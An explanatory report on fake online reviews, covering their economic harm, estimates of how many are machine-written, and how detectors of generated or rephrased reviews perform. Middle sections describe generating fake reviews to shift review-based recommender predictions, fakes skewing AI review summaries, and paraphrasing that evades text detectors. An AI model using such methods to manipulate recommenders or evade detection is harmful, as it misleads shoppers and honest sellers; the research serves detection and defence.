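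The gains did not last. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. He and her colleagues had thought that sellers might be using fake reviews to get good but unknown products noticed, but in that case real customers would have liked the products and kept the ratings up. The economists concluded that sellers buy fake reviews mostly for low-quality products. This makes fake reviews worse than ordinary advertising, because they steer shoppers towards products that other customers regret buying.

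### What buyers lose

Sales data show that fake reviews help sell products, but not what each shopper would have chosen without them. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on this question with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant browsed a copy of an Amazon page and picked one of five products at the same price. One was better than the rest, one was worse and three were average. Some participants saw fake positive reviews of the worst product, and others saw no fake reviews.

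In an experiment by Akesson and colleagues, fake reviews made people more likely to choose a worse product and cost them about 12 cents for every dollar spent. The effect was smaller among people who did not trust reviews, and a short lesson about fake reviews cut the loss by 44%. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, finds awareness campaigns of little use against fake reviews. Both findings could hold if a lesson helps just before a purchase and its effect then fades, but the experiment did not track later purchases. Participants also had no reason to suspect a seller of anything beyond faking reviews, and the 12-cent estimate applies to a page where the worst product always has fake reviews.

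Money is not the only possible loss. Osborne points out that fake reviews can lead people to dangerous products or services.

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (2025), a study of Amazon, distinguishes two harms of fake reviews: they mislead shoppers about the products they praise, and they make shoppers doubt ratings in general. This doubt hurts honest sellers. Suppose, for example, that half of all products are good, every good product has five stars, and a bad product has five stars only if its seller bought them. If sellers buy ratings for 20% of bad products, 83% of five-star products are good. But if shoppers believe that sellers do this for 50% of bad products, they will put that share at 67%, and an honest seller's rating will lose value even though the product has not changed.

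The researchers measured misinformation by observing which products bought fake reviews. They measured mistrust by asking shoppers how common they thought fakes were, with a reward to encourage careful answers. They then put both into a model of how shoppers choose. According to UCLA Anderson Review, honest products end up cheaper, but the bad purchases that misinformation causes fully cancel this benefit to buyers. The lower prices fit the calculation above, since a seller whose five stars count for less has to compete on price. The researchers had no Amazon without fake reviews to observe, so they simulated one, and the results depend on how well the model describes shoppers.

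### What honest sellers lose

Fake reviews hurt an honest seller when rivals use them to praise themselves or to attack the seller. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, found evidence of both by comparing two travel sites. Only customers could review a hotel on Expedia, while anyone could on TripAdvisor. A hotel's real quality should affect its reviews on both sites in much the same way, so a systematic difference suggests fake reviews on TripAdvisor.

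"Promotional Reviews: An Empirical Investigation of Online Review Manipulation" (2014) assumes that independent hotels whose owners have only one hotel gain most from faking reviews, and that branded chain hotels whose owners have several gain least. The hotels with most to gain had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours had more negative ones. Differences between the two sites' guests might explain the positive reviews, but would not easily explain the negative reviews of neighbouring hotels. The method cannot show which individual reviews were fake.

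Some scammers post fake one-star reviews on a company's Google page and demand payment to remove them. ConsumerAffairs' *Small businesses hit by global scam of fake negative Google reviews* reports that the watchdog group Fake Review Watch has tracked more than 150 businesses targeted in this way. The group's founder, Kay Dean, says the scammers use AI tools to write convincing reviews in bulk.

Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that manipulated reviews on Apple's App Store raised an app's sales rank within a week, even when the reviews were negative. Posting fake negative reviews of a competitor's app could therefore help that app. Curious users risk little by trying a free or cheap app, so the finding may not carry over to dentists or roofers, whose customers have more to lose from a bad choice.

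Osborne also describes how honest sellers are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves because they have no effective way to get redress. A seller who gives in recovers some of the lost business, but the ratings become even less informative for shoppers.

### Platforms and trust

Fake reviews can drive shoppers away from a platform and may bring legal liability, but in the short run they also sell goods, and a marketplace earns from each sale. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, in theory, Amazon's revenue is highest when fake reviews are plentiful and customers believe them. Amazon does police reviews, and *Misinformation and Mistrust* concerns its incentives, not its intentions. According to Osborne, Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

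It is unclear whether shoppers have lost trust in reviews. In July 2026, Mudambi and Schuff, two marketing and commerce professors, published a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* titled "Online consumer reviews can no longer be trusted". They argue that review systems are increasingly vulnerable, according to Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026). Their argument is about whether people should trust reviews, but most American consumers in Omnisend's January survey said they do.

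Digital Commerce 360 cites that survey alongside Capital One research in which 82% of consumers said they had come across a fake review in the past year. Because people are so poor at recognizing fakes, the 82% figure measures how many had suspected a review, and their suspicions may have been wrong. The surveys suggest that people trust reviews in general but doubt particular ones. If so, mistrust may have done less damage so far than misinformation.

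### When fake praise hurts the seller

The economic studies mostly show that fake reviews are profitable, at least for a while. But Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, studied businesses caught manipulating their reputation on sites such as Yelp, and the university says they fare badly. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reported in October that such businesses can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust.

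In a YouGov survey for Yelp of more than 2,350 people who use reviews, 83% said they would avoid a business if they learned it had fake or paid reviews, according to BestLyfe Group's *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026). Yelp has an interest in the result, and people do not always act as they say they would.

Both findings concern businesses that were exposed, so they do not show that cheating is unprofitable in general, which depends on the risk of exposure. If fake reviews raise a business's revenue by 5% and exposure would cost it 30%, cheating loses money on average only when the chance of exposure is above one in six. Shoppers almost never expose a fake by reading it, so the risk has to come from platforms, investigators and courts. The one-star reviews that He and her colleagues observed penalize sellers even without exposure, but a seller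 who can abandon a product and list a new one may not mind them.

### How many reviews are fake

The most careful official estimate comes from the United Kingdom. For *The impact of online fake reviews* (2023), a study for the UK Department for Business and Trade, the consultancy Alma Economics trained a classifier on known fake reviews and ran it on 2.1 million product reviews from nine British shopping sites. It estimated that 11 to 14% of reviews for common products were fake. Alma Economics sells research, not detection software, so it had no obvious reason to want a high figure. However, a classifier can lose most of its accuracy on reviews unlike those it learned from, as Mukherjee and colleagues found when they moved from commissioned fakes to Yelp. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how closely the known fakes resemble those on the nine sites.

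Estimates of machine-written reviews come mainly from companies that sell detection. The Transparency Company, which uses software to detect fake reviews, analyzed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and judged nearly 14% likely fake, ABC News reported in December 2024. It had a "high degree of confidence" that a machine had written all or part of 2.3 million of the reviews, about 3%. It first saw such reviews in large numbers in mid-2023. DoubleVerify, a software company, reported a "significant increase" in machine-written reviews of phone and television apps, some of which hijacked the user's device or ran advertisements constantly.

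The highest figure comes from Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting machine writing. *1 in 5 Luxury Hotel Reviews Are AI-Generated in 2025*, by Lambert, the company's director of marketing and sales, applied that software to Google reviews of 100 four- and five-star hotels in ten American cities. The software flagged 15% of the reviews since 2020 and over 20% of those from 2025.

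| Estimate by | What it does | Reviews | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and Zervas | Academic research | Yelp restaurants | 16% | Reviews Yelp's filter removed |
| Alma Economics | Consultancy, working for the UK government | Nine UK shopping sites | 11 to 14% | Fake |
| The Transparency Company | Detects fake reviews | Home, legal and medical services | Nearly 14% | Fake |
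| The Transparency Company | Detects fake reviews | Home, legal and medical services | About 3% | Partly or wholly machine-written |
| Originality.ai | Sells a detector of machine writing | Long reviews of luxury hotels | Over 20% in 2025 | Machine-written |

The three estimates of fakes are close, but they cover different sites and years and use different methods, and nobody can check them against the true figure. They cannot show whether fakes have become more common.

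### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

The share of reviews that a detector flags is not the share that a machine wrote. Some flagged reviews are false alarms, and the detector misses some machine-written ones. If s is the true share of machine-written reviews, r the detector's recall and p its false positive rate, the flagged share f is

f = s × r + (1 − s) × p

The first part is the machine-written reviews that the detector catches, and the second is the human ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for s gives

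s = (f − p) / (r − p)

If a detector with 90% recall flags 6% of the reviews on a site, the estimated share that is machine-written depends almost entirely on the detector's false positive rate.

| False positive rate | True share of machine-written reviews | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 84% |
| 3% | 3.4% | 52% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 6% | 0% | 0% |

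Many detectors have false positive rates above 5% on short texts. If a detector with a 5% rate flags 6% of a site's reviews, about 1% of the reviews are machine-written and, because of the base-rate problem, more than four in five flags are wrong. With a false positive rate of 1%, the flagged share is nearly correct. If the rate is above 6%, the formula gives a negative share, so the assumed rates cannot both be right for that site.

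Low recall can push the estimate the other way. With a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 50%, the same 6% flag rate would mean that a machine wrote about 10% of the reviews. Recall is also harder to measure than the false positive rate, which a researcher can estimate by running the detector on reviews from before 2022, nearly all of which people wrote. Measuring recall requires a sample of known machine-written reviews from the site, which nobody has. Researchers can substitute reviews they generate themselves, but a forger may use another model or edit the results.

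Lambert's hotel figures show how much the false positive rate matters. The detector flagged 0.9% of reviews before the jump of 2022 and 10% after it, although ChatGPT came out only on the last day of November that year. Other writing programs existed, but they are unlikely to have written a tenth of luxury hotel reviews. If most of the 10% were false alarms, correcting for them lowers the 2025 share from 20% to about 12.5%, assuming 90% recall. If the true false positive rate is 0.9%, the corrected share is about 21%. The detector could not have had both rates unless the reviews had changed in some way, and there is no way to tell from the study which rate is closer to the truth in 2025.

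Two of Lambert's choices probably raise the figure further. The study counted a review as machine-written whenever the software put the chance above 50%, which is a low threshold. It also left out reviews of fewer than 100 words. Detectors work better on longer texts, but Pangram Labs says that machine-written reviews tend to be long, so their share would be higher in the study than on the site as a whole.

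The Transparency Company's 3% has the opposite weakness, because a company that counts only cases it is very sure of will have few false alarms but miss many machine-written reviews. If its false positive rate were 0.5% and its recall 50%, the true share would be about 5%. If the false positive rate were 3%, the true share would be close to zero. ABC News does not give either rate.

### Machine-written does not mean fake

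Even a perfect count of machine-written reviews would include reviews by honest customers who used AI to polish their writing. ABC News reports that some people who are not native English speakers use AI to get the language of their reviews right. Amazon and Trustpilot allow this if the review reflects a genuine experience. Sherry He, who worked on the study of Facebook groups, told ABC News that AI can make honest reviews more informative, and that platforms should look at the behaviour of bad actors instead of discouraging these customers.

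Star ratings do not show whether the reviews the detector flagged were fake or written by real guests with a chatbot's help. Of the hotel reviews that Lambert flagged, 57% gave five stars and could be from hotels praising themselves, while 21% gave one star and could be from rivals, extortionists or angry guests using a chatbot. Without the ratings of the unflagged reviews, it is impossible to tell whether the flagged ones were unusually positive. Luxury hotels also attract foreign visitors, who have more reason than most guests to want help with their English.

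No published estimate gives the share of machine-written reviews that are fake, and that share matters for the headline numbers. If 20% of reviews were machine-written and a quarter of those were fake, machine-written fakes would make up 5% of all reviews. If 90% of them were fake, they would make up 18%. The public does not distinguish between machine-written and fake reviews either, since 88% of the review readers in YouGov's survey opposed AI-generated reviews.

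### Reviews that software reads

Fake reviews can now do harm without persuading any human reader. Many sites feed reviews into software that selects what to show, so a fake review can affect shoppers who never see it.

Recommender systems, which predict what each user will like, are one example. Some of them read the text of reviews, because text helps when a product has few ratings. Adding false profiles, ratings or reviews to make such a system promote or demote a product is called **shilling**. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation*, showed that a program can write reviews for this purpose. They judged each fake by its prediction shift:

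prediction shift = average over users of (predicted rating with the fake − predicted rating without it)

In one illustration, adding a single review raises a product's predicted rating for a user from 4.5 to 5 stars. The review generator first learned to write ordinary reviews of a product from its existing ones. Training against a recommender then rewarded it for shifting the predicted ratings, writing fluently and staying close to what real reviewers had mentioned. These goals conflict, because a review that repeats "fantastic" over and over may shift the prediction, but any reader will recognise it as fake.

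The generated reviews shifted the predictions of three kinds of recommender on Amazon and Yelp data. The shift was at least 40.5% larger on Amazon and 82.6% larger on Yelp than with any competing method. People who read the reviews found them fluent and informative. These percentages compare attacks with one another and do not show how many more shoppers an attack would bring to a product in a real shop. The method also needs access to the predicted ratings, which shops do not usually publish. Chiang and colleagues also found that recommenders trained on the generated reviews were much harder to manipulate, which offers a partial remedy.

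AI summaries of reviews are a more immediate concern, because millions of shoppers see them. Amazon, for example, shows a short one for a product's reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that such summaries give fake reviews disproportionate influence. The software identifies recurring themes and reports the general feeling about each. Fake reviews resemble one another more than honest ones do, so they create recurring themes and dominate them.

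In a hypothetical example, a vacuum cleaner has 80 honest reviews and 20 fakes. The honest reviews cover many topics, and only eight mention ease of use, four positively and four negatively. All 20 fakes call the machine easy to use, so they make up 20% of the reviews but 71% of the mentions of ease of use. A summary would report that customers find the machine easy to use, since 24 of 28 mentions are positive, although the honest customers who mentioned it were evenly split. A shopper who read all 100 reviews might notice that the praise was oddly uniform, but one who read only the summary would miss this.

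Zhai and Ching found evidence of this pattern in Amazon's own summaries. Rewriting would probably not weaken the pattern much, because rewrites of one review keep its subject matter, which is what summaries are based on.

An AI shopping assistant may read the reviews and recommend a product without showing the shopper the reviews or how many there were. Neither Chiang's team nor Zhai and Ching tested an assistant, so the size of the risk from fake reviews is unknown. The chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested missed nearly all the fakes, but a newer assistant could compare thousands of reviews at once and check them against professional tests or return rates, if the shop gave it access.

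### How much of the damage is due to AI?

None of these economic studies isolates the damage that AI adds. Luca's revenue records, the hotel comparison and the data from Facebook groups all predate ChatGPT. Alma Economics and *Misinformation and Mistrust* count fake reviews whether a person or a machine wrote them. Estimating the harm due to AI means guessing how much harm fake reviews would do if people still had to write them all, then subtracting that from the harm they do now.

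*Combat AI With AI* comes closest to a measurement. It ran a detector of machine-written reviews on Yelp and compared the results with records of restaurant visits. The flagged reviews gave higher ratings than the others, were easier to read and came from less established accounts. They were more common at restaurants with fewer visitors. This does not show that the reviews drove diners away, because low demand may well have come first. Luca and Zervas had already found that restaurants with weak reputations are the ones that cheat. The less visited restaurants could also have customers who are newer to Yelp and write in a way that the detector wrongly flags.

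AI could increase the harm from fake reviews by making each one more persuasive or by making them more numerous. There is little sign that it makes them more persuasive, since Knight and colleagues found ChatGPT's wording no more convincing than a customer's own. ChatGPT writes well enough to replace a hired writer, but this finding gives no reason to expect each fake review to have a larger effect on sales.

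The number of fake reviews depends on more than the expense of writing them. For a seller who buys reviews through a Facebook group, writing is a minor expense. If the product costs $20 and the commission is $5, a chatbot might save part of the $5 but none of the $20. On a site where anyone can post, writing is a larger part of the work, although the forger still needs accounts that the site does not remove. AI should therefore have made the most difference on these sites, and the extortion by one-star review that Dean describes takes place on one of them.

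The hotel study suggests a way to test this. If cheap text generation has produced more fakes, the gap in star ratings between sites where anyone can post and sites where only customers can should have widened after November 2022, most of all for independent hotels and their neighbours. Honest guests who polish their reviews would not produce that pattern, because polishing does not change the star rating.

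## Detecting generated and rewritten text (2023 to 2026)

Every estimate of how many reviews are machine-written depends on a detector, which must find signs of machine writing in a few dozen words. Since 2023, researchers have reported accuracies from about 60% to above 99% on customer reviews. The range is wide mostly because the tests differ. Detectors do well on reviews that a familiar program wrote from scratch, and much worse on text from other sources. Rewritten reviews are harder to detect because a program chose the words but a real customer supplied the content.

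### Three kinds of detector

A **trained classifier** is a program that researchers adjust on labelled examples of human-written and machine-written reviews until it can separate the two. Most researchers start from a free language model such as RoBERTa or DistilBERT, which has already learned much about grammar and word use, so a few thousand reviews are enough. The classifier can use any regular difference between the two sets, including differences that nobody has noticed. This method relies on the reviews on a site resembling the ones used in training.

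A **probability test** measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word of the review a probability, and the usual summary is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(word i | the words before it))

where n is the number of words. A perplexity of 34 means that the text was as hard to predict as if the writer had drawn each word from 34 equally likely candidates. The test needs a language model and a cut-off, and it assumes that programs write more predictably than people. Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023), in *ChatGPT or Human?*, used GPT-2 to measure restaurant reviews of one or two sentences. The human reviews averaged 84 and ChatGPT's averaged 34. The two groups still overlapped, and the least predictable review of all, with a perplexity of 1,732, was one of ChatGPT's.

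A **watermark** is a hidden pattern that the model's maker adds to everything the model writes. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words before each new word. The program then slightly favours the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the words in a human text will be green by chance. Anyone with the key can count them and compute

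z = (green words − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one. If 70% of a program's words are green, z is about 2.5 for a text of 40 words and 8 for one of 400. A person would reach the first figure by luck roughly once in a hundred reviews, and the second practically never.

The false positive rate of a watermark can therefore be calculated, and it does not depend on how the customer writes. But the method requires every company whose models people use to cooperate, and no company can enforce a watermark in a model that people run on their own computers. The studies of customer reviews below tested classifiers and probability tests, not watermarks. *MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024) summarizes research on other kinds of text, in which trained classifiers averaged 95% accuracy and beat probability tests and watermarks, but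 only on the kind of text they were trained on.

### Why short reviews are hard

All three methods add up small pieces of evidence, one word at a time, so they need length. An invented example shows how much. Suppose a detector gives every word a score, and words in machine-written reviews score 0.05 higher on average than words in human ones. Single words vary far more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over a whole review varies less, because high and low scores cancel out, and its standard deviation is 0.5/√n for a review of n words. The gap between the two kinds of review, in standard deviations, is

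separation = 0.05 / (0.5/√n) = 0.1 × √n

| Words | Separation | Accuracy when half the reviews are machine-written | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 62% | 16% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 69% | 26% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 84% | 64% |
| 1,600 | 4.0 | 98% | 99% |

A detector that would catch nearly two thirds of machine-written news articles would catch one in six machine-written reviews of 40 words. Many reviews are about that long. The real reviews in Meng's experiment averaged 36 words, and the Booking.com reviews that Ignat and colleagues collected averaged 49 words in English and 30 in Korean.

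The calculation treats words as independent, but words in real text are not, so evidence builds up more slowly. However, a trained classifier may find a much larger difference per word than the made-up figure in the calculation. Schäfer and colleagues tested their classifier on Google reviews generated by three models that were not used in its training. Its F1 score was 99.94% on reviews of 100 to 300 words and 99.37% on reviews of 20 to 100 words. The gap from 100% was about ten times as large for the shorter reviews, but it was small for both.

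Longer machine-written texts can also be hard to detect. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) tested 18 detectors on academic peer reviews, which usually run to hundreds of words. It used 788,984 machine-written examples and still found individual reviews difficult to identify.

### Scores on a familiar generator

Most studies train a classifier on reviews from one or two programs and then test it on other reviews from the same programs. Gambetti and Han (2023) did this in *Combat AI With AI* before using their detector on Yelp. According to *Ensemble learning approach for distinguishing human and computer-generated Arabic reviews* (Alhayan and Himdi, 2024), Gambetti and Han had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, write a counterpart to each of 12,000 New York restaurant reviews by holders of Yelp's Elite badge. They then trained GPT-Neo, a small free language model, to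 tell the two sets apart, and it was right 95.51% of the time.

All the human-written reviews used to train the detector came from Elite members, Yelp's most practised reviewers. The detector may therefore have learned to treat their style as typical of human writing, and flagged some ordinary customers' reviews for being written differently. This could partly explain why the Yelp reviews it flagged tended to be simpler and to come from less established accounts.

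In *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate Reputation Management*, Loke and GC (2025) wanted a tool that companies could use to monitor their reputation. They gave GPT-3.5 the first 20 words of each of 1,500 real Amazon reviews and had it write the rest, keeping the sentiment and length of the original. This took half an hour and cost 8 euros. A classifier using four features of the text distinguished the generated reviews from 1,500 human reviews with 98.50% accuracy and 99.34% precision. If half the test reviews were machine-written, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.7%.

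Loke and GC then estimated that almost 10% of a sample of Amazon reviews posted between December 2022 and July 2023 were machine-written. If the false positive rate was 0.7%, the corrected share would still be nearly 10%, but at 5% it would be little more than half that. The higher rate is possible because the human-written reviews used for training dated from 2014 or earlier, and customers may have written differently by 2023. Loke and GC also compared their estimate with results from Fakespot and ReviewMeta, but those tools are meant to detect fake reviews in general, so agreement with them would not confirm the estimate.

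Antonio (2025) created a collection of generated hotel reviews for *Improving trust in online reviews*. Adding measured features of the text to a numerical representation of its words made detection significantly more accurate. Simple numerical representations worked well on simpler datasets.

Ignat and colleagues made the largest multilingual comparison, with 10,000 real hotel reviews from Booking.com and 10,000 written by GPT-4, in ten languages. Generating the reviews cost between $250 and $300. In English, GPT-4's reviews were more complex and harder to read than the real ones. GPT-4 used more adjectives than the customers in English and most of the other languages, but fewer in German. The researchers trained a multilingual relative of RoBERTa to tell the real reviews from the generated ones, and its success depended on the language, the hotel's location and whether the review was positive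 or negative.

A contest on product reviews in two related Indian languages gave similarly uneven results. The entry by Achamaleh, Abiola and colleagues (2025), described in *CIC-NLP@DravidianLangTech 2025*, scored 0.96 out of 1 in Tamil and 0.88 in Malayalam.

Some detection scores depend heavily on how researchers built the data. Alhayan and Himdi reached 90% accuracy on 40,000 Arabic reviews, but the human half consisted of Amazon reviews translated into Arabic with Google Translate. Adjectives made up 6.3% of the words in the generated half and 0.46% in the human half, which is probably a larger gap than would exist between ordinary customers and a program. Bader and colleagues (2023), whose work Alhayan and Himdi summarize, reported 79% accuracy on reviews of Facebook's mobile app. Two thirds of those reviews were real, so labeling every review real would have been 67% accurate.

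| Study | Human reviews | Generator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetti and Han | 12,000 by Yelp Elite members | GPT-3 | 95.5% accuracy |
| Loke and GC | 1,500 from Amazon | GPT-3.5 | 98.5% accuracy |
| Buscaldi and Liyanage | 800 of Chicago hotels | GPT-2, GPT-3, TinyLlama | F1 of 93 to 99.7, depending on the classifier |
| Alhayan and Himdi | 20,000 from Amazon, translated | GPT-2 and ULMFiT | 90% accuracy |
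| Bader and colleagues | 4,000 of Facebook's app | ChatGPT | 79% accuracy |

Buscaldi and Liyanage (2024) compared the honest Chicago hotel reviews collected by Ott's team with reviews from three generators. A classifier that only counted words distinguished them with an F1 score of 96%. Generated reviews tended to state that some part of the hotel "was" good or bad, while guests mentioned objects such as doors and coffee. GPT-2 was the oldest generator, but its reviews were the hardest to detect because they most resembled human ones. Reviews from newer models can be easier to detect because their fluent, tidy style differs consistently from human writing.

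### New generators and new subjects

Platforms rarely know which program produced a fake review, so Schäfer and colleagues tested their classifier on reviews from new generators and on text from RAID, a public benchmark. The classifier's score fell on RAID.

| Test text | Generators | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Google reviews from the training collection, held out | The six used in training | 99.98% |
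| New Google reviews, 100 to 300 words | Three new ones | 99.94% |
| Reviews of health apps, 20 to 100 words | Three new ones | 99.59% |
| RAID film reviews | Mostly older ones | 40.58% |
| RAID news articles | Mostly older ones | 35.55% |
| RAID Reddit posts | Mostly older ones | 30.39% |

Changing the generator, or even moving from reviews of local businesses to reviews of health apps, made almost no difference to the detector's performance, but the detector was useless on another research team's data, even on film reviews. The researchers had used the same 50 instruction templates for the old and new generators, and they suspect that the detector learned to recognize traces of those templates. A real forger would use different instructions, so the near-perfect scores on new generators are weaker evidence than they seem that the detector would catch real fake reviews.

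A second classifier, trained on RAID's news articles, made the opposite error and labelled every Google review as machine-written, including those by people. Training a classifier on all four collections raised its scores above 95% on each of them. This is practical as long as a site can keep adding examples of new kinds of text, but the classifier may still fail on kinds missing from its training data. Juuti's team reached a similar conclusion in 2018.

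Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026), in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, tried to make up for unfamiliar text by giving the detector something to look up. Their system works in three steps:

1. A RoBERTa classifier estimates the probability that a review is fake. If this is below 30% or above 70%, the system accepts the answer.
2. For the uncertain reviews in between, a search finds the 20 most similar among 768,683 Yelp reviews, each labelled by Yelp's filter.
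3. A language model, a small version of Meta's Llama, reads the review, the three closest matches and the share of fakes among the 20, then decides and gives a reason.

The researchers trained the classifier on fake reviews that Ott's team had paid people to write and on reviews that Yelp had filtered. They tested the system on similar reviews, on a separate set of hotel reviews, and on the Amazon and GPT-2 reviews from Salminen's team. For the last two sets, they also measured the effect of adaptation (further training on labelled reviews from the new set).

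| Test set | Share of fakes | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 30% | 82% | 74% | 63% |
| Hotel reviews, no adaptation | 10% | 77% | 20% | 45% |
| Hotel reviews, after adaptation | 10% | 86% | 35% | 33% |
| Salminen's reviews, no adaptation | 50% | 63% | 64% | 58% |
| Salminen's reviews, after adaptation | 50% | 84% | 81% | 88% |

The 63% is partly due to a change of task, since the system had learned to separate honest reviews from deceptive ones but was tested on separating human-written reviews from machine-generated ones. Adaptation helped a great deal. In a larger test, the system reached an F1 score of 0.90 after training on 2,264 reviews, fairly close to the 0.97 that Salminen's own classifier reached after training on 32,375. But like Anshuman's score on the same collection, this result covers only text from models of 2018 and 2019.

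The hotel test is closer to real use because only one review in ten was fake. After adaptation, two thirds of the reviews the system flagged were genuine, and it missed two thirds of the fakes. Its 86% accuracy is lower than the roughly 90% it would have scored by calling every review genuine. The researchers advise against using it on its own in such conditions.

Looking up similar reviews and consulting the language model raised precision in every test and lowered recall, with no significant change in the F1 score. Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that making the classifier more cautious might have had the same effect, but they did not test this. The extra steps do give a human moderator evidence to check. The language model judged one genuine restaurant review fake, partly because the review began "GREAT CORN" in capitals, but reached the right answer when given the retrieved reviews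 and the figures about them.

### What rewording removes and what it leaves

Mitrović and colleagues also tested their detectors on real restaurant reviews that ChatGPT had rephrased. They discarded any that it returned unchanged.

| Detector | Reviews written from scratch | Rephrased reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 98% accuracy | 79% accuracy |
| Perplexity test | 84% accuracy | 69% accuracy |

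For equal numbers of both kinds of review, 98% accuracy corresponds to a separation of about 4.1 standard deviations and 79% to about 1.6, so rephrasing reduced the separation by roughly 60%. By the length calculation, a site would need six or seven times as much text to make up for the loss, and these reviews were only a sentence or two long.

Rewording removes most traces of the person who wrote the review. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for ChatGPT-Rephrased Fake Review Detection Using DistilBERT* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT rephrased Yelp reviews, it corrected spelling, wrote out numbers, lengthened short sentences, and replaced plain words with fancier ones. In one restaurant review, it changed "groups and files" to "groups and families".

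The rewrite kept the three visits, the tournament, the breakfasts and the sandwiches. Those details make detection harder, because a lack of detail is one of the main signs of a review that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. The customer's original text also limits how the program can reword it. A short sentence about good prices has only a few natural rewordings, and a person might have used any of them.

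The same 2025 study nevertheless reported 97.25% accuracy in separating 1,000 real reviews from 1,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had rephrased. It used DistilBERT, as Mitrović's team had, so the increase from 79% was not due to the choice of model. Its reviews ran from 10 to 150 words, which gave the classifier more evidence. The study also reduced words to their basic forms before training, and accuracy without this step was 94.25%. Subject matter was of little help in telling the reviews apart, since some of the rephrased reviews came from the same originals as the real ones.

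The study took its real reviews from the previous five years, so customers may have written some of them with a chatbot. A further test on rewrites by Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gave 95% accuracy, but it used only 15 from each. The two studies suggest that a site can train a detector for rephrased reviews of a familiar kind. The 97% figure is probably an upper limit, and both studies simply asked ChatGPT to rephrase reviews.

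Detectors that were not trained on rewritten text do much worse at spotting it. Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The power of text similarity in identifying AI-LLM paraphrased documents*, had ChatGPT paraphrase 2,224 BBC news articles from 2004 and 2005. RADAR, a free detector of machine-generated text, classified almost all of the paraphrases as human-written, although the articles averaged well over 300 words. Deliberate rewording lowers detection rates further.

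### Comparing a review with its source

Someone who has the original text can ask an easier question, namely whether one text derives from the other. Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues noticed that two ChatGPT rewrites of the same text resemble each other more than either resembles the original. Their method uses this in three steps:

1. Compare the suspicious text directly with the original. If about 80% of it matches, it is a copy.
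2. Otherwise, have ChatGPT rewrite the original, to produce a reference text.
3. Measure how many sequences of three or more words the reference shares with the suspicious text and with the original. If it shares more with the suspicious text, label that text a ChatGPT rewrite.

The method needs no training, and it was right 96.23% of the time on the news articles. But the comparison texts in that test were rewrites by Gemini, so the score measures how well the method distinguishes ChatGPT's rewrites from Gemini's. That would help a publisher identify which company's program copied its articles. A review site wants to catch both kinds of rewrite, so it would have to produce a reference with every widely used model. The test also included no independent human accounts of the same events, so it gives no false positive rate for honest writers.

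The same team had earlier applied the idea to hotel reviews. Schäfer and colleagues list the dataset from that work as 6,000 ChatGPT rewrites of reviews of 20 hotels from 2002 to 2008. Hospitality.today's *Paraphrased fake reviews* (2025), a trade summary of a journal article, probably describes the same work. According to the summary, existing detectors identify generated reviews reasonably well but struggle with paraphrased ones, and the pattern method scored over 90% on the main measures and beat many commercial and free tools.

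The source of a copied news article is easy to guess, but a review site would first have to find the original among millions of reviews. Jindal and Liu's kind of word-overlap comparison would miss it, but a search by meaning might find it. Kostin's system already searches 768,683 reviews for the most similar ones, although it uses them only for their labels.

Similarity alone is weak evidence, because honest customers of one restaurant write about the same dishes. Shared unusual details are much stronger evidence. Suppose one review in 10 mentions brunch, one in 50 mentions several visits in a weekend and one in 500 mentions a baseball tournament. If these details were unrelated, all three would appear together in one review out of 250,000. Two players from the same team could still both mention them, so a match justifies a closer look but isn't proof.

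In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that chatbot companies run a similar search. Three of them had built the paraphrasing system for style transfer in 2020. The company would store what its model writes and search the store for texts with the same meaning as a suspicious one. A reworded text would still match because rewording has to keep most of the meaning. As with a watermark, every company would have to take part, and a match would show only that the model had produced the text, which could be an honest customer's review that the model had polished.

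Searching a site for an earlier matching review can distinguish a reworded copy of another customer's review from a customer's own draft improved by a chatbot. Detectors that look only at wording cannot do this. If someone rewords another customer's review, the search finds the original, with an earlier date and another name. If a customer has a chatbot improve her own draft, the search finds no source because she never posted the draft. The search fails when the original comes from a different site, and it would wrongly flag a customer who posts one experience in two places under different names.

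### Honest customers whose reviews look machine-written

The 2025 study of rephrased reviews labels them all fake, although genuine reviews are polished in exactly the same way. A detector that finds 97% of the rewritten fakes will therefore also flag about 97% of the polished genuine reviews.

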